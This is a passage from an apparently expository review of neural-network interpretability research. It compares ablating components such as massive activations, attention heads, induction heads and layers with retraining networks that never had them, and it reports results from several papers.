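A better replacement value can help without fully solving the problem, and the choice of which heads to remove together can matter more. Gong and colleagues tested how well removing one head at a time could identify the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. The damage scores ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time with zeros, 69% with resampling and 75% with means. When they removed the name movers first, the figure was between 94% and 97% whichever replacement value they used.

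### When zeros make a circuit look better

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that the choice of replacement value could matter little in one test of a circuit and enormously in another. The model had the same basic design as GPT-2 Small, with 46,080 components, each an MLP unit or one channel of an attention head. For each prediction, Oskin calculated how much every component directly added to or subtracted from the logit of the predicted token. The circuit consisted of the largest contributors needed to reach 90% of the total, typically about 50 components.

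| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the circuit: how often the prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Replace everything else: how often the prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The three replacement values gave similar results when Oskin replaced only the circuit, because each one removed a large contribution to the answer. When Oskin replaced everything except the circuit, the prediction stayed the same 11 times as often with zeros as with resampling.

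Oskin attributes this to the zeroing rather than to the circuit. In the intact model, most of what components add at a given position counts against the predicted token. These opposing contributions were typically 20 times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes them too, so the predicted token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. Using means or resampled values instead adds contributions back at the position, and the few components left in the circuit rarely outweigh them. In a related test on the same model, zeroing every component at the position still gave the original token for 12% of predictions.

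This result complicates the rule that the gentlest replacement is the right one, because zeros were the gentlest of the three here and Oskin considers them the least informative. Li and Janson's loss gives some protection because it compares all the model's probabilities with the original ones, and so penalizes a model that has become too confident. Oskin's test measures only whether the top token stays the same.

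However, Oskin also found small circuits with a replacement other than zero. A search added and removed components, checking against the known answer at each step, until it found a small set that could produce the token. Oskin tried replacing each layer's missing output with zeros and with a linear prediction from the layer's input. The typical set had 16 components with zeros and 18 with the predictions, after excluding cases in which the predictions alone gave the right token.

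### What a constant cannot make up for

Even the best constant leaves every other weight unchanged, so in the linear two-unit example it still leaves an error of 1, while relearning the weights leaves none. This error remains because the other weights have not been adjusted to make better use of the information that is left, not because the constant adds false information (spoofing).

A researcher could also let the replacement value depend on the other units, much as statisticians replace one input to a model with a value drawn to fit the other inputs. Inside a network, however, the other units nearly determine each unit's value, so the best-fitting replacement would be close to the original output and the ablation would remove almost nothing. A low damage score would then show that the information was available elsewhere in the layer, but not that the network had been getting it from there.

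By the earlier inequality, the damage from optimal ablation is an upper limit on the damage that remains after retraining without the unit, provided that both use the same data and the same loss against the correct answers. When optimal ablation does almost no damage, a network of that design can therefore do the task about equally well without the unit, and there is no need to train one to check. When the damage is large, the unit may be supplying something that no narrower network could learn to compute, or the remaining weights may only need to adjust. Only further training can distinguish these two cases.

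## Massive activations, zeroed and trained away

Researchers have zeroed massive activations in trained language models and also trained new models that never develop them. Comparing the results helps show whether severe damage from ablation means that language models need these activations, or only that the ablated model came to depend on them.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. At each token, the residual stream is a list of numbers whose positions are called dimensions. Meta's LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 of them. Sun and colleagues count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 values qualified. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

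In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in only two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. Their size hardly depends on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise. (Its lead author is Shangwen Sun, not the Mingjie Sun who led the 2024 paper.) One or two early blocks add the huge values to the residual stream, where they remain until blocks near the end add values of the opposite sign. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when they came first in a text. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so each attention block applies the same linear formula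 to it in every text.

### How massive activations attract attention

An attention head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from that token and each earlier one. Comparing the query with the key of token i gives a score sᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all available tokens j)

An attention head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. The weights always add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

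Massive activations help create attention sinks because of normalization. Before each block, LLaMA2 divides a token's activations by their root mean square (the square root of the average squared value). Suppose a token has activations of 2,557 and −1,507 in two dimensions and 0.2 in the other 4,094. The root mean square is about 46, so the small activations shrink to about 0.004. Only the two large ones still matter, and they are much the same in every text. The token's key and value vectors are therefore almost constant, and an attention head can learn queries that match the key.

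Sun and colleagues found that the sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same numbers to the attention output at every later token. These numbers therefore act as a bias, although the architecture has no explicit bias there.

The same arithmetic may explain why zeroing is so harmful. Without the two large values, the root mean square in the example falls to 0.2, so normalization turns all the remaining values into 1. The next block receives values about 230 times larger than those it received at that token in training, and the constant key is gone.

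### Zeros and means in LLaMA2

Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in two LLaMA2 models at the layer where they first appear, then ran the later layers as normal. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5.47 corresponds to a loss of 1.70, the same as if the model chose evenly among 5.47 tokens each time. They also measured average accuracy on five question-answering tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

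| Massive activations | 7B: perplexity on WikiText | 7B: accuracy | 13B: perplexity on WikiText | 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four values destroyed the 7B model's ability to predict text. Its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, around 40% on these tests. In the 13B model, ablation raised the loss by about 7.07. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect.

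Setting the massive activations to their means instead of zero did not measurably increase perplexity, so their small variations carry almost no useful information about the text.

For the unit that always outputs 5, a similar result meant that a network could do without the unit. That doesn't follow here, because massive activations go through normalization and then affect the softmax, instead of feeding directly into a weighted sum with a bias. Setting them to their means also leaves the huge constants and the attention sinks they support in place. Mean ablation therefore shows that the model doesn't need these values to vary, but not whether it needs the constants.

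### Training with explicit attention biases

Sun and colleagues tested this by giving each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra key k′ and value v′, which the model learns during training and which do not come from any token. The head's output becomes:

(sum of pᵢvᵢ over the tokens) + p′v′

Here p′ is the weight on the extra key, and all the weights still add up to 1. A head can therefore put its spare attention on k′ and add a learned constant to its output without using a real token.

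They compared this model with an ordinary GPT-2 and with one that had a learned extra token at the start of every text. They trained each model for 50,000 steps on about two billion tokens, and all three reached 3.04 on held-out text. The paper labels this figure a perplexity, but it is almost certainly a loss, equivalent to a perplexity of about 21, because a perplexity of 3.04 would be far too low for a model this small.

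Only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations, and it performed as well as the others to two decimal places. Zeroing massive activations in LLaMA2, by contrast, had been catastrophic. The models differ greatly in size, so these results don't show how zeroing the activations and training without them would compare in a single model.

Sun and colleagues removed the massive activations, but the extra keys took over their function. The new model put most of its attention on those keys, even in the first layer. The experiment shows that a model can get its attention biases from another source, but it doesn't show that a model can work without them.

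Three other ways of adding biases failed to prevent massive activations. One fixed k′ and v′ at zero, which absorbs spare attention but adds nothing to the output. Another added a learned constant directly to the output, so a head could not vary the amount from token to token. The third added an extra dimension to the queries and keys. These failures suggest that a substitute has to absorb spare attention and also let the head vary how much of a constant it adds to the output, but later experiments found a substitute that works differently.

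### Letting heads turn themselves down

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The model calculates these numbers from the current token:

gated output = head output × σ(XW)

X is the normalized residual stream at that token, W is a set of learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When a head's gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

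Qiu and colleagues trained models on 400 billion tokens. Each model has 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for any one token. In the table, "largest activation" means the largest value in each layer, averaged across layers.

| Gate | Largest activation | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
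| On the values, before attention combines them | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On each head's output, but the same for every token | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On each head's output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate on each head's output nearly eliminated massive activations and attention sinks, and it lowered perplexity. The gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads lowered perplexity less, to 5.953.

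The loss of massive activations does not explain all of the improvement. The gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 also lowered perplexity, even though it left massive activations almost as large as before. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute more complicated functions.

Gating the values shrank the largest activations to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token, so attention sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that massive activations can also exist without sinks. They trained seven-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that concentrate on the first token.

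| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function applied to each value instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, calculated from the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
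| Training loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Changing the normalization greatly reduced massive activations, but the attention sinks remained. Training only on predictions late in a text reduced the sinks, while massive activations grew. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the two usually occur together because normalization is normally placed before each block, not because the combination is necessary. They interpret sinks as a substitute for gates that lets attention heads ignore distant tokens when only nearby ones are useful.

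In most of these experiments, the models could still perform the same function in another way. The model with the bounded function still used the first token as a stable reference point, and the gated model had an explicit way to turn heads down. The models trained on late positions come closer to working without sinks, because they received no substitute. But they were also trained on a different task, and their activations were still enormous.

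Other evidence suggests that models can avoid massive activations at larger scales or by different means. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the gate from Qiu and colleagues in some of its layers. Gating did not have its usual effect in the paper's own experiments, but the models tested had only about a million parameters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that finished training on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. Its developers had replaced Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, with one chosen to avoid favouring particular dimensions.

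### Changing a model that is already trained

Gates that help a model trained from scratch can harm one that has already learned to work without them. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added gates to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models only during fine-tuning. The models with gates did worse on all five tests than versions fine-tuned without them. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the four-billion-parameter model scored 49.45% with gates and 53.61% without, and the eight-billion-parameter model scored 52.66% with gates and 60.09% without.

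Shi and colleagues suggest that adding gates during fine-tuning disrupts what the model has already learned. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already rely on attention sinks, and a short run may not be enough to reorganize them. Someone who tried gates only during fine-tuning might conclude that models need sinks, but the results of training from scratch contradict this.

Fine-tuning worked much better in another of their experiments. In every layer after massive activations appear, they set the attention block's whole input at the first token to zero. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 64.43% to 37.89% when they did this to a fine-tuned model. When they fine-tuned the original model with the zeros in place, it reached 62.24%, which recovered about 92% of the lost accuracy.

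This too may have left the model with a substitute. A zeroed token still takes part in the softmax. If its key and value are zero, a head can put spare attention on it and add nothing to the output. The model may have learned to use this token in place of its old sink.

The recovery was also less complete for mathematics. A model fine-tuned on mathematics with the massive activations zeroed scored 14.59% on grade-school problems, compared with 20.26% for one fine-tuned normally. Shi and colleagues zeroed the activations in many layers during training but in only one during the test, and this mismatch may explain part of the gap.

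### The case that massive activations are functional

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested one possible explanation for massive activations that would make them an unnecessary by-product of model design. The residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the representation that becomes the model's answer, and training might produce massive activations as a stable channel in this shared space. If so, a model that keeps its answer separate from its intermediate work should not need them.

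Vemula built a model with a scratch stream, which blocks can write to and erase from, and a protected stream, which they can only add to. By the end of training, the model computes its predictions from the protected stream alone. At one setting, the design produces almost exactly the same outputs as an ordinary transformer, so it allows a well-controlled test of the effect of separating the streams.

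The largest models had 290 million parameters. Vemula looked for the dimension with the largest values and measured three things:

- **Relative size** is its average magnitude divided by that of the median dimension.
- **Start-token concentration** is its magnitude at the first token divided by its average magnitude at all tokens.
- **Persistence** is the share of layers in which the same dimension is the largest.

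| Model | Relative size | Start-token concentration | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Two streams (protected stream) | 7.0 | 3.36 | 0.58 |
| Two streams, with a stronger penalty for adding to the protected one | 6.3 | 4.69 | 0.96 |

Outliers still formed in the protected stream. They were smaller than in the ordinary model but much more concentrated on the first token, and penalizing additions to the stream concentrated them further. Training also rebuilt the outliers in smaller models with 160 million parameters. All four 290-million-parameter models had similar perplexity, from 55.4 to 57.7. Vemula concludes that massive activations are probably functional, because training rebuilds them wherever the model gets its answer.

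The experiment is good evidence against the idea that massive activations exist only because one stream serves two functions. It also shows that shrinking these activations can leave the underlying pattern, a stable feature at the first token, in place. Measuring only the largest value would not reveal that the pattern remains.

But training may keep producing a feature even when the model could perform as well without it. In the same experiment, the model with normalized queries and keys had a start-token concentration of only 0.13, and its perplexity was as good as the others'. The ordinary model had a concentration of 1.01, so its largest dimension was not concentrated at the first token. The outliers in this experiment were also far smaller than the massive activations in LLaMA2, and Vemula trained each design only once.

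The two-stream model also kept the standard normalization before each block, and it had no gates on its attention heads. Sun, Canziani and colleagues would expect massive activations to return under those conditions, so their explanation is compatible with Vemula's results.

Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, also found massive activations hard to remove. In ordinary models, most of the weights that take in the residual stream largely ignore the massive dimensions, while blocks keep adding to those dimensions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained three versions of a 1.28-billion-parameter model, constraining some of these input weights in each so that they could not ignore any dimension. When they constrained the weights that produce attention values, massive activations shrank but survived, and other parts of the model ignored them more strongly instead.

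Perplexity was 14.21 in the ordinary model and 14.67, 14.24 and 13.67 in the three altered ones. Since massive activations survived, these figures do not measure how much losing them would harm performance.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vemula accepts that models can have much smaller outliers with little or no increase in perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues accept that attention sinks are useful in a model without gates. Vemula also cites a 2026 proof by Ran-Milo that transformers with softmax attention need sinks for certain tasks in which the model should act only when a trigger appears. The two sides still disagree about whether the stable feature at the first token is necessary or whether a gate could replace it.

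The retraining results support the second answer for ordinary language modelling. Whether a model needs massive activations depends on what else its design provides. Zeroing them in LLaMA2 could not have shown this, because it left the rest of the design unchanged.

### A possible benefit that perplexity would miss

Two models with the same perplexity may still differ in other ways. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations protect a model against small changes that an attacker makes to its input to cause errors. A rectifier unit switches on or off when its weighted sum crosses zero. If one input to that sum is enormous, the sum is usually far from zero, so a small change in the other inputs won't switch the unit. In several kinds of network, massive activations and resistance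 to attack increased together during training.

Fahradyan and colleagues also zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia-160M. Its next-token accuracy fell from 41.21% to 21.09%, and the share of its predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 6.64% to 0.98%. Zeroing six random activations lowered these figures only to 40.55% and 6.05%.

Zeroing the massive activations damaged the model's ordinary predictions so badly that its greater instability could be part of the same general failure. These results therefore don't establish that a model needs massive activations to resist attacks. A better test would be to attack a gated model and an ordinary one with the same perplexity, since each would have been trained with the activations it has.

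## Layers, attention heads and circuits removed before and after training

Researchers have also removed larger components, such as whole layers and attention heads, both before and after training. The two kinds of experiment rarely use exactly the same network, so other differences between the networks matter when comparing the results.

### Deleting a layer

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from two kinds of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In a 15-layer VGG network, where each layer passes its output only to the next, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The other classifier was a residual network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 modules, and an error rate of about 6%. Deleting one module usually made no noticeable difference, and deleting one of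 the few that shrink the image had only a modest effect.

The difference comes from skip connections, which carry a module's input around it and add it to the module's output:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

Deleting module i from the residual network removes fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) but leaves yᵢ₋₁, so the next module still receives most of the input it had in training. In the VGG network, the next layer receives the deleted layer's input, which it was not trained to use.

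A path from input to output can go through each module or skip it, so 54 modules create 2⁵⁴ paths. Deleting ten modules leaves about one path in a thousand, but short paths survive much more often. A path through x modules survives only if none of them is among the d deleted, so the surviving share is C(54 − d, x) / C(54, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x modules from n. With ten modules deleted, 34% of paths through five modules survive, but only 0.04% of those through 27. Veit and colleagues found that paths of 5 to 17 modules supplied almost all of the gradient during training. The error rate with ten modules deleted was only about 20%.

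A residual network trained from scratch using a random 23 of its 54 modules for each batch learned only from relatively short paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. All 54 modules took part in training at some point, so this result doesn't show that the network needs only 23.

As with single units, the lowest training loss a VGG network can reach without a given layer is no higher than the loss of a trained network with that layer deleted. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained VGG networks of several depths from scratch on CIFAR-10, and their results give a rough idea of how large the difference can be.

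| Layers | Test error, plain training | Test error, with weight decay and batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| 13 | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| 16 | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| 19 | 12.1% | 6.9% |

Weight decay discourages large weights, and batch normalization rescales each layer's outputs. The 13-layer network did at least as well as the 16-layer one either way, so leaving out three layers before training did not hurt performance. Deleting a single layer after training ruined the network that Veit and colleagues tested. That network had a different design, with equally wide layers, so the two results do not compare the effects of removing the same layer before and after training. But the difference in design is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

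### Resetting a layer to random weights

Zhang and colleagues also tested erasing what a trained layer had learned without removing the layer. They either returned its weights to the random values they had before training or drew new random values from the same distribution. All the other layers kept their trained weights.

In a small classifier of handwritten digits, replacing any layer's trained weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Restoring a layer's initial weights did this only in the first layer and had little effect in the others. Neither set of weights contains anything learned from the data, so the loss of learning cannot explain why the new random weights did so much more harm. The likely reason is that the other layers had trained alongside weights that started from the initial values, so they still functioned when those values were restored.

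In residual networks, many blocks could be reset in either way with little harm, probably because the skip connections carried most of the signal. Zhang and colleagues then compared resetting these blocks with training networks that never learned to use them. The "blocks" in the table are all but the first in each stage of the network.

| Network and images | Intact | One block reset (average) | Trained with all the blocks frozen at random values | Trained without the blocks |
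|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

All figures are test error. The third column is not directly comparable with the last two because it shows the effect of resetting one block, while they cover changes to all the blocks. Resetting all the blocks at once is a fairer comparison, and it badly damaged the deeper trained networks on CIFAR-10. Training without the same blocks raised the error there by less than one percentage point.

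Training ResNet152 on ImageNet without the blocks raised its error by almost ten points, so as a group the blocks did something that the much smaller network could not learn to do. Resetting one block at a time raised the error by only 0.7 points, which would have made each block look dispensable.

### Removing a layer and a shared path with it

In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studied networks that label every position in a long sequence, such as a stretch of DNA. Each convolution combines only nearby positions, so designers add blocks that let the network use information from farther away. Tian measured how much these blocks contribute by deleting them from trained networks and by training networks without them.

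On simulated genomes, deletion made the blocks look 8.3 times as valuable as retraining did. On real human genetic data, the ratio was 16.1.

Most of the excess came from normalization layers inside the blocks. Such a layer replaces the value at position t with

z_t = γ(x_t − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole sequence, and γ and β are learned. Every position affects μ, so every output contains some information about the entire sequence, however short the network's reach. The influence of any one distant position is tiny, but together the other positions have as much influence on z_t as x_t itself.

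This summary can be very useful when the same label continues for long stretches. In one artificial task, a network whose convolutions reached only nine positions got 96.7% of labels right. The best possible accuracy was 97.6% using all 4,096 positions, and should have been only about 54.8% using nine.

Deleting the blocks from a trained network also deletes their normalization layers, which removes part of the summary that the remaining layers had learned to use. A network trained without the blocks gets the summary from its remaining normalization layers. When Tian changed the normalization to treat each position separately, deleting the blocks and retraining without them gave nearly the same results.

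Changing one feature of the design removed most of the gap, which is unusually direct evidence of why the two measures differ. The ratios apply only to networks that normalize along the sequence, and standard language models do not. But deleting any block may remove more than the function a researcher intends to remove.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises its logit. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it. "Dursley" is therefore marked as having followed "Mrs", and the induction head uses this mark to find the token to copy.

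Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. They measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative result means the model gains more from the extra text.

In-context learning improves suddenly early in training, just as induction heads form. Ablating these heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning, from the start of the sudden improvement to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues considered similar evidence from small models with MLP layers only suggestive, and they did not ablate their largest models.

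Olsson and colleagues also changed which networks could form induction heads. A normal one-layer model cannot form them, because they need two heads in sequence, and it never shows the sudden improvement. The researchers let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which replaces the first head. One-layer models then improved suddenly too. This agrees with the ablations, although a one-layer model also lacks much else that deeper models have.

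In models with MLP layers, completing a copied sequence depends on other components as well as induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports an experiment that zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models and tested how well the models could still complete a copied sequence. In OPT-125M, the effect was 9.6 standard deviations above the average for random heads, but in the GPT-2 family it was weak or not statistically significant. Zeroing the MLP block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

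### One head left out of eight

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, removed the same attention heads both before and after training. Their model had two attention layers of eight heads each. Every example showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a new image to label. The labels changed randomly from one example to the next, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. The model reached 99.99% accuracy.

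Several heads in the second layer became induction heads. Ablating any one of them barely changed accuracy, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal lowered it by about 1%. Keeping only Head 3 and ablating the other seven left accuracy at about 98%. The weaker heads did less well alone, although some still performed strongly.

Singh and colleagues then trained eight new models, each with a different second-layer head switched on and the other seven switched off from the start. All eight learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full model. A head that could not fully solve the task alone after ordinary training could therefore learn to do so if the others were off throughout training. The extra heads sped up learning but weren't necessary for the final result.

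These models all started from the same random weights, so it makes some sense to compare the same head across them. Head 3 learned fastest alone and also became the strongest head in the full model. But Head 1 was the third slowest when trained alone and the second to emerge in the full model, perhaps because Head 3 had helped it there.

### Language models trained without a reason to copy

Real language models do many things besides copying, so the two operations could have different effects on different abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a language model with one billion parameters while removing the incentive to form induction heads. They left a token's prediction out of the loss whenever that token and the one before it had appeared together earlier in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The repeated text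 remained in the model's input, but predicting the repetition did not lower the loss.

The table below compares this model with one trained normally. The tasks, such as naming a country's capital, begin with five solved examples and require an answer that isn't in the prompt.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Copying not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence (step 5,000) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
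| Heads that strongly match earlier patterns | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy on 34 example tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Loss on ordinary text (step 5,000) | 2.67 | 3.76 |

Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying (93.5%) and little effect on the loss (2.70), so the damage to copying came from losing those particular tokens rather than from having fewer tokens.

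The model did not develop another way to copy, which is unsurprising because training no longer rewarded copying. It also performed worse than the ordinary model on text as a whole. But it learned to use worked examples about as well as the ordinary model, and at about the same point in training. Heads that identify which task the examples demonstrate still formed, and ablating them still harmed performance.

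The ordinary model did worse when the examples didn't include the right answer, partly because it tended to copy an answer from them. The results also varied by type of task. On three tasks involving whole sentences, suppressing copying reduced accuracy from 39.2% to 9.4% with ordinary examples, but raised it from 4.7% to 18.1% when none of the examples had the right answer.

These results and the ablations by Olsson and colleagues partly concern different abilities. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens depends heavily on copying, since so much text repeats itself. Şahin and colleagues found that this gap improved suddenly in the ordinary model but seemed to worsen in the model that was not rewarded for copying. When they measured the gap only on tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly. The ablations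 may therefore show that this measure depends on induction heads without showing that models need those heads to learn tasks from examples.

The comparison is also limited because Şahin and colleagues removed a reason to copy rather than the heads themselves, and a few weaker pattern-matching heads remained. Accuracy on many of the tasks was also low even in the ordinary model. The main result comes from one training run per method, though two further runs and a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

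When a trained model already has a second way of doing a task, ablation can also reveal it directly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished induction heads that copy single tokens from others that copy whole words or concepts. When they ablated the single-token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The models could still convey the meaning, but they needed the ablated heads to copy nonsense tokens exactly.

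Models can use another mechanism for exact copying if their design provides one. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component for copying. In one test on models with 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of the network contained only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet these models copied better. The copying function moved to a different component, just as explicit biases took over the function of massive activations.

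### Suppressing attention to syntax

In language models trained to fill in missing words, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found that pruning these heads did more harm than pruning others. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023; a different Chen from the one who studied high-weight neurons) argued that this was only weak evidence that a model needs such heads to handle grammar. They raised much the same objection to ablation as Leavitt and Morcos, and added that ablation cannot show whether a model needed the heads to learn.

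They therefore trained versions of BERT, a widely studied model of this kind, with an extra term in the loss:

loss = word-prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

The term uses the largest attention weight between the two words in each linked pair. A positive λ suppresses attention to syntax, and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests, run here after fine-tuning. BLiMP tests grammar by having the model choose the acceptable sentence from each pair, so random guessing scores 0.50.

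| Attention to syntax | Word-prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Training without the component did lasting harm here, which agrees with the pruning results. Chen and colleagues conclude that models need syntactic attention to develop some grammatical abilities. Still, the model trained without syntactic attention scored well above chance on grammar, so it handled some of the sentences another way.

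The penalty may also have done more than remove specialized heads, because it discourages every head from attending strongly to grammatically linked words, which are often the most useful for predicting a missing word. Some of the harm could come from making information from those words harder to access, even if the model did not need heads that specialize in syntax.

The suppressed model's loss dropped sharply about 6,000 steps into training, earlier than the ordinary model's did, and for a while the suppressed model performed better. Chen and colleagues infer that it had learned another useful strategy, which competes with syntactic attention and seems to rely less on how words are linked. In ordinary training, the model adopts syntactic attention before the other strategy has fully developed.

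Whether the model could still acquire syntactic attention depended on how long training suppressed it. Suppressing it for only 3,000 steps slightly improved the model, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting the suppression penalty during the sharp drop at around 6,000 steps produced the worst models on every measure. After much longer suppression, the usual sudden emergence of syntactic attention never occurred. In image classifiers, by contrast, the harm came from suppressing class selectivity early in training.

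### Ablation at successive checkpoints

Researchers can ablate a component at checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, to see when the network starts to depend on it. Singh and colleagues did this for the first-layer heads in their small model. Early in training, these heads contributed directly to the answer. By the end, removing their direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01%, because they affected the answer almost entirely through the second layer.

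A network can also keep depending on a head after the head's direct contribution has shrunk. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) follows heads in OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, that favour an answer copied from the prompt. Their combined direct contribution to that answer peaked at 0.71 after nine billion tokens of training and was about 0.02 to 0.05 at most later checkpoints. Yet silencing them had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens as after 168 billion. The heads were selected anew at each checkpoint, so they may not have been exactly the same ones throughout.

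A head can also become important only late in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a task in which language models go through a phase of wrongly preferring a repeated name. A head that counteracts this preference was weak when performance was worst and became strong around the time performance recovered. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, replacing the head's output with its mean cut the average margin in favour of the right name from 3.79 to 1.13. The model still chose correctly 77.7% of the time, and a one-billion-parameter model did so 99.3% of the time after the same operation. So, at least in the fully trained models, other components could support the right answer without this head.

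In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found a similar difference between models when studying words with more than one meaning, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models' ability to separate the meanings jumped early in training, as certain heads began attending to the word that settles the meaning. Ablating those heads did more harm in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million, which had more heads of this kind.

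In all of these experiments, the component was present throughout training up to each test, so the results don't show how the network would have developed without it. To study learning, Singh and colleagues clamped activations, holding them at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the network learned.

A simplified version of their example shows why this can give a different answer. Suppose a network has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and its loss is ½(1 − abc)², so it needs all three to succeed. The slope of the loss with respect to a is −(1 − abc)bc. If all three start at 0.1, the slope has a size of about 0.01, so a barely changes at first. If b and c are clamped at 1 during training, the size is 0.9 and a starts learning immediately. Setting b and c to 1 only when testing each checkpoint would still show slow learning in a, because b and c were small early in training.

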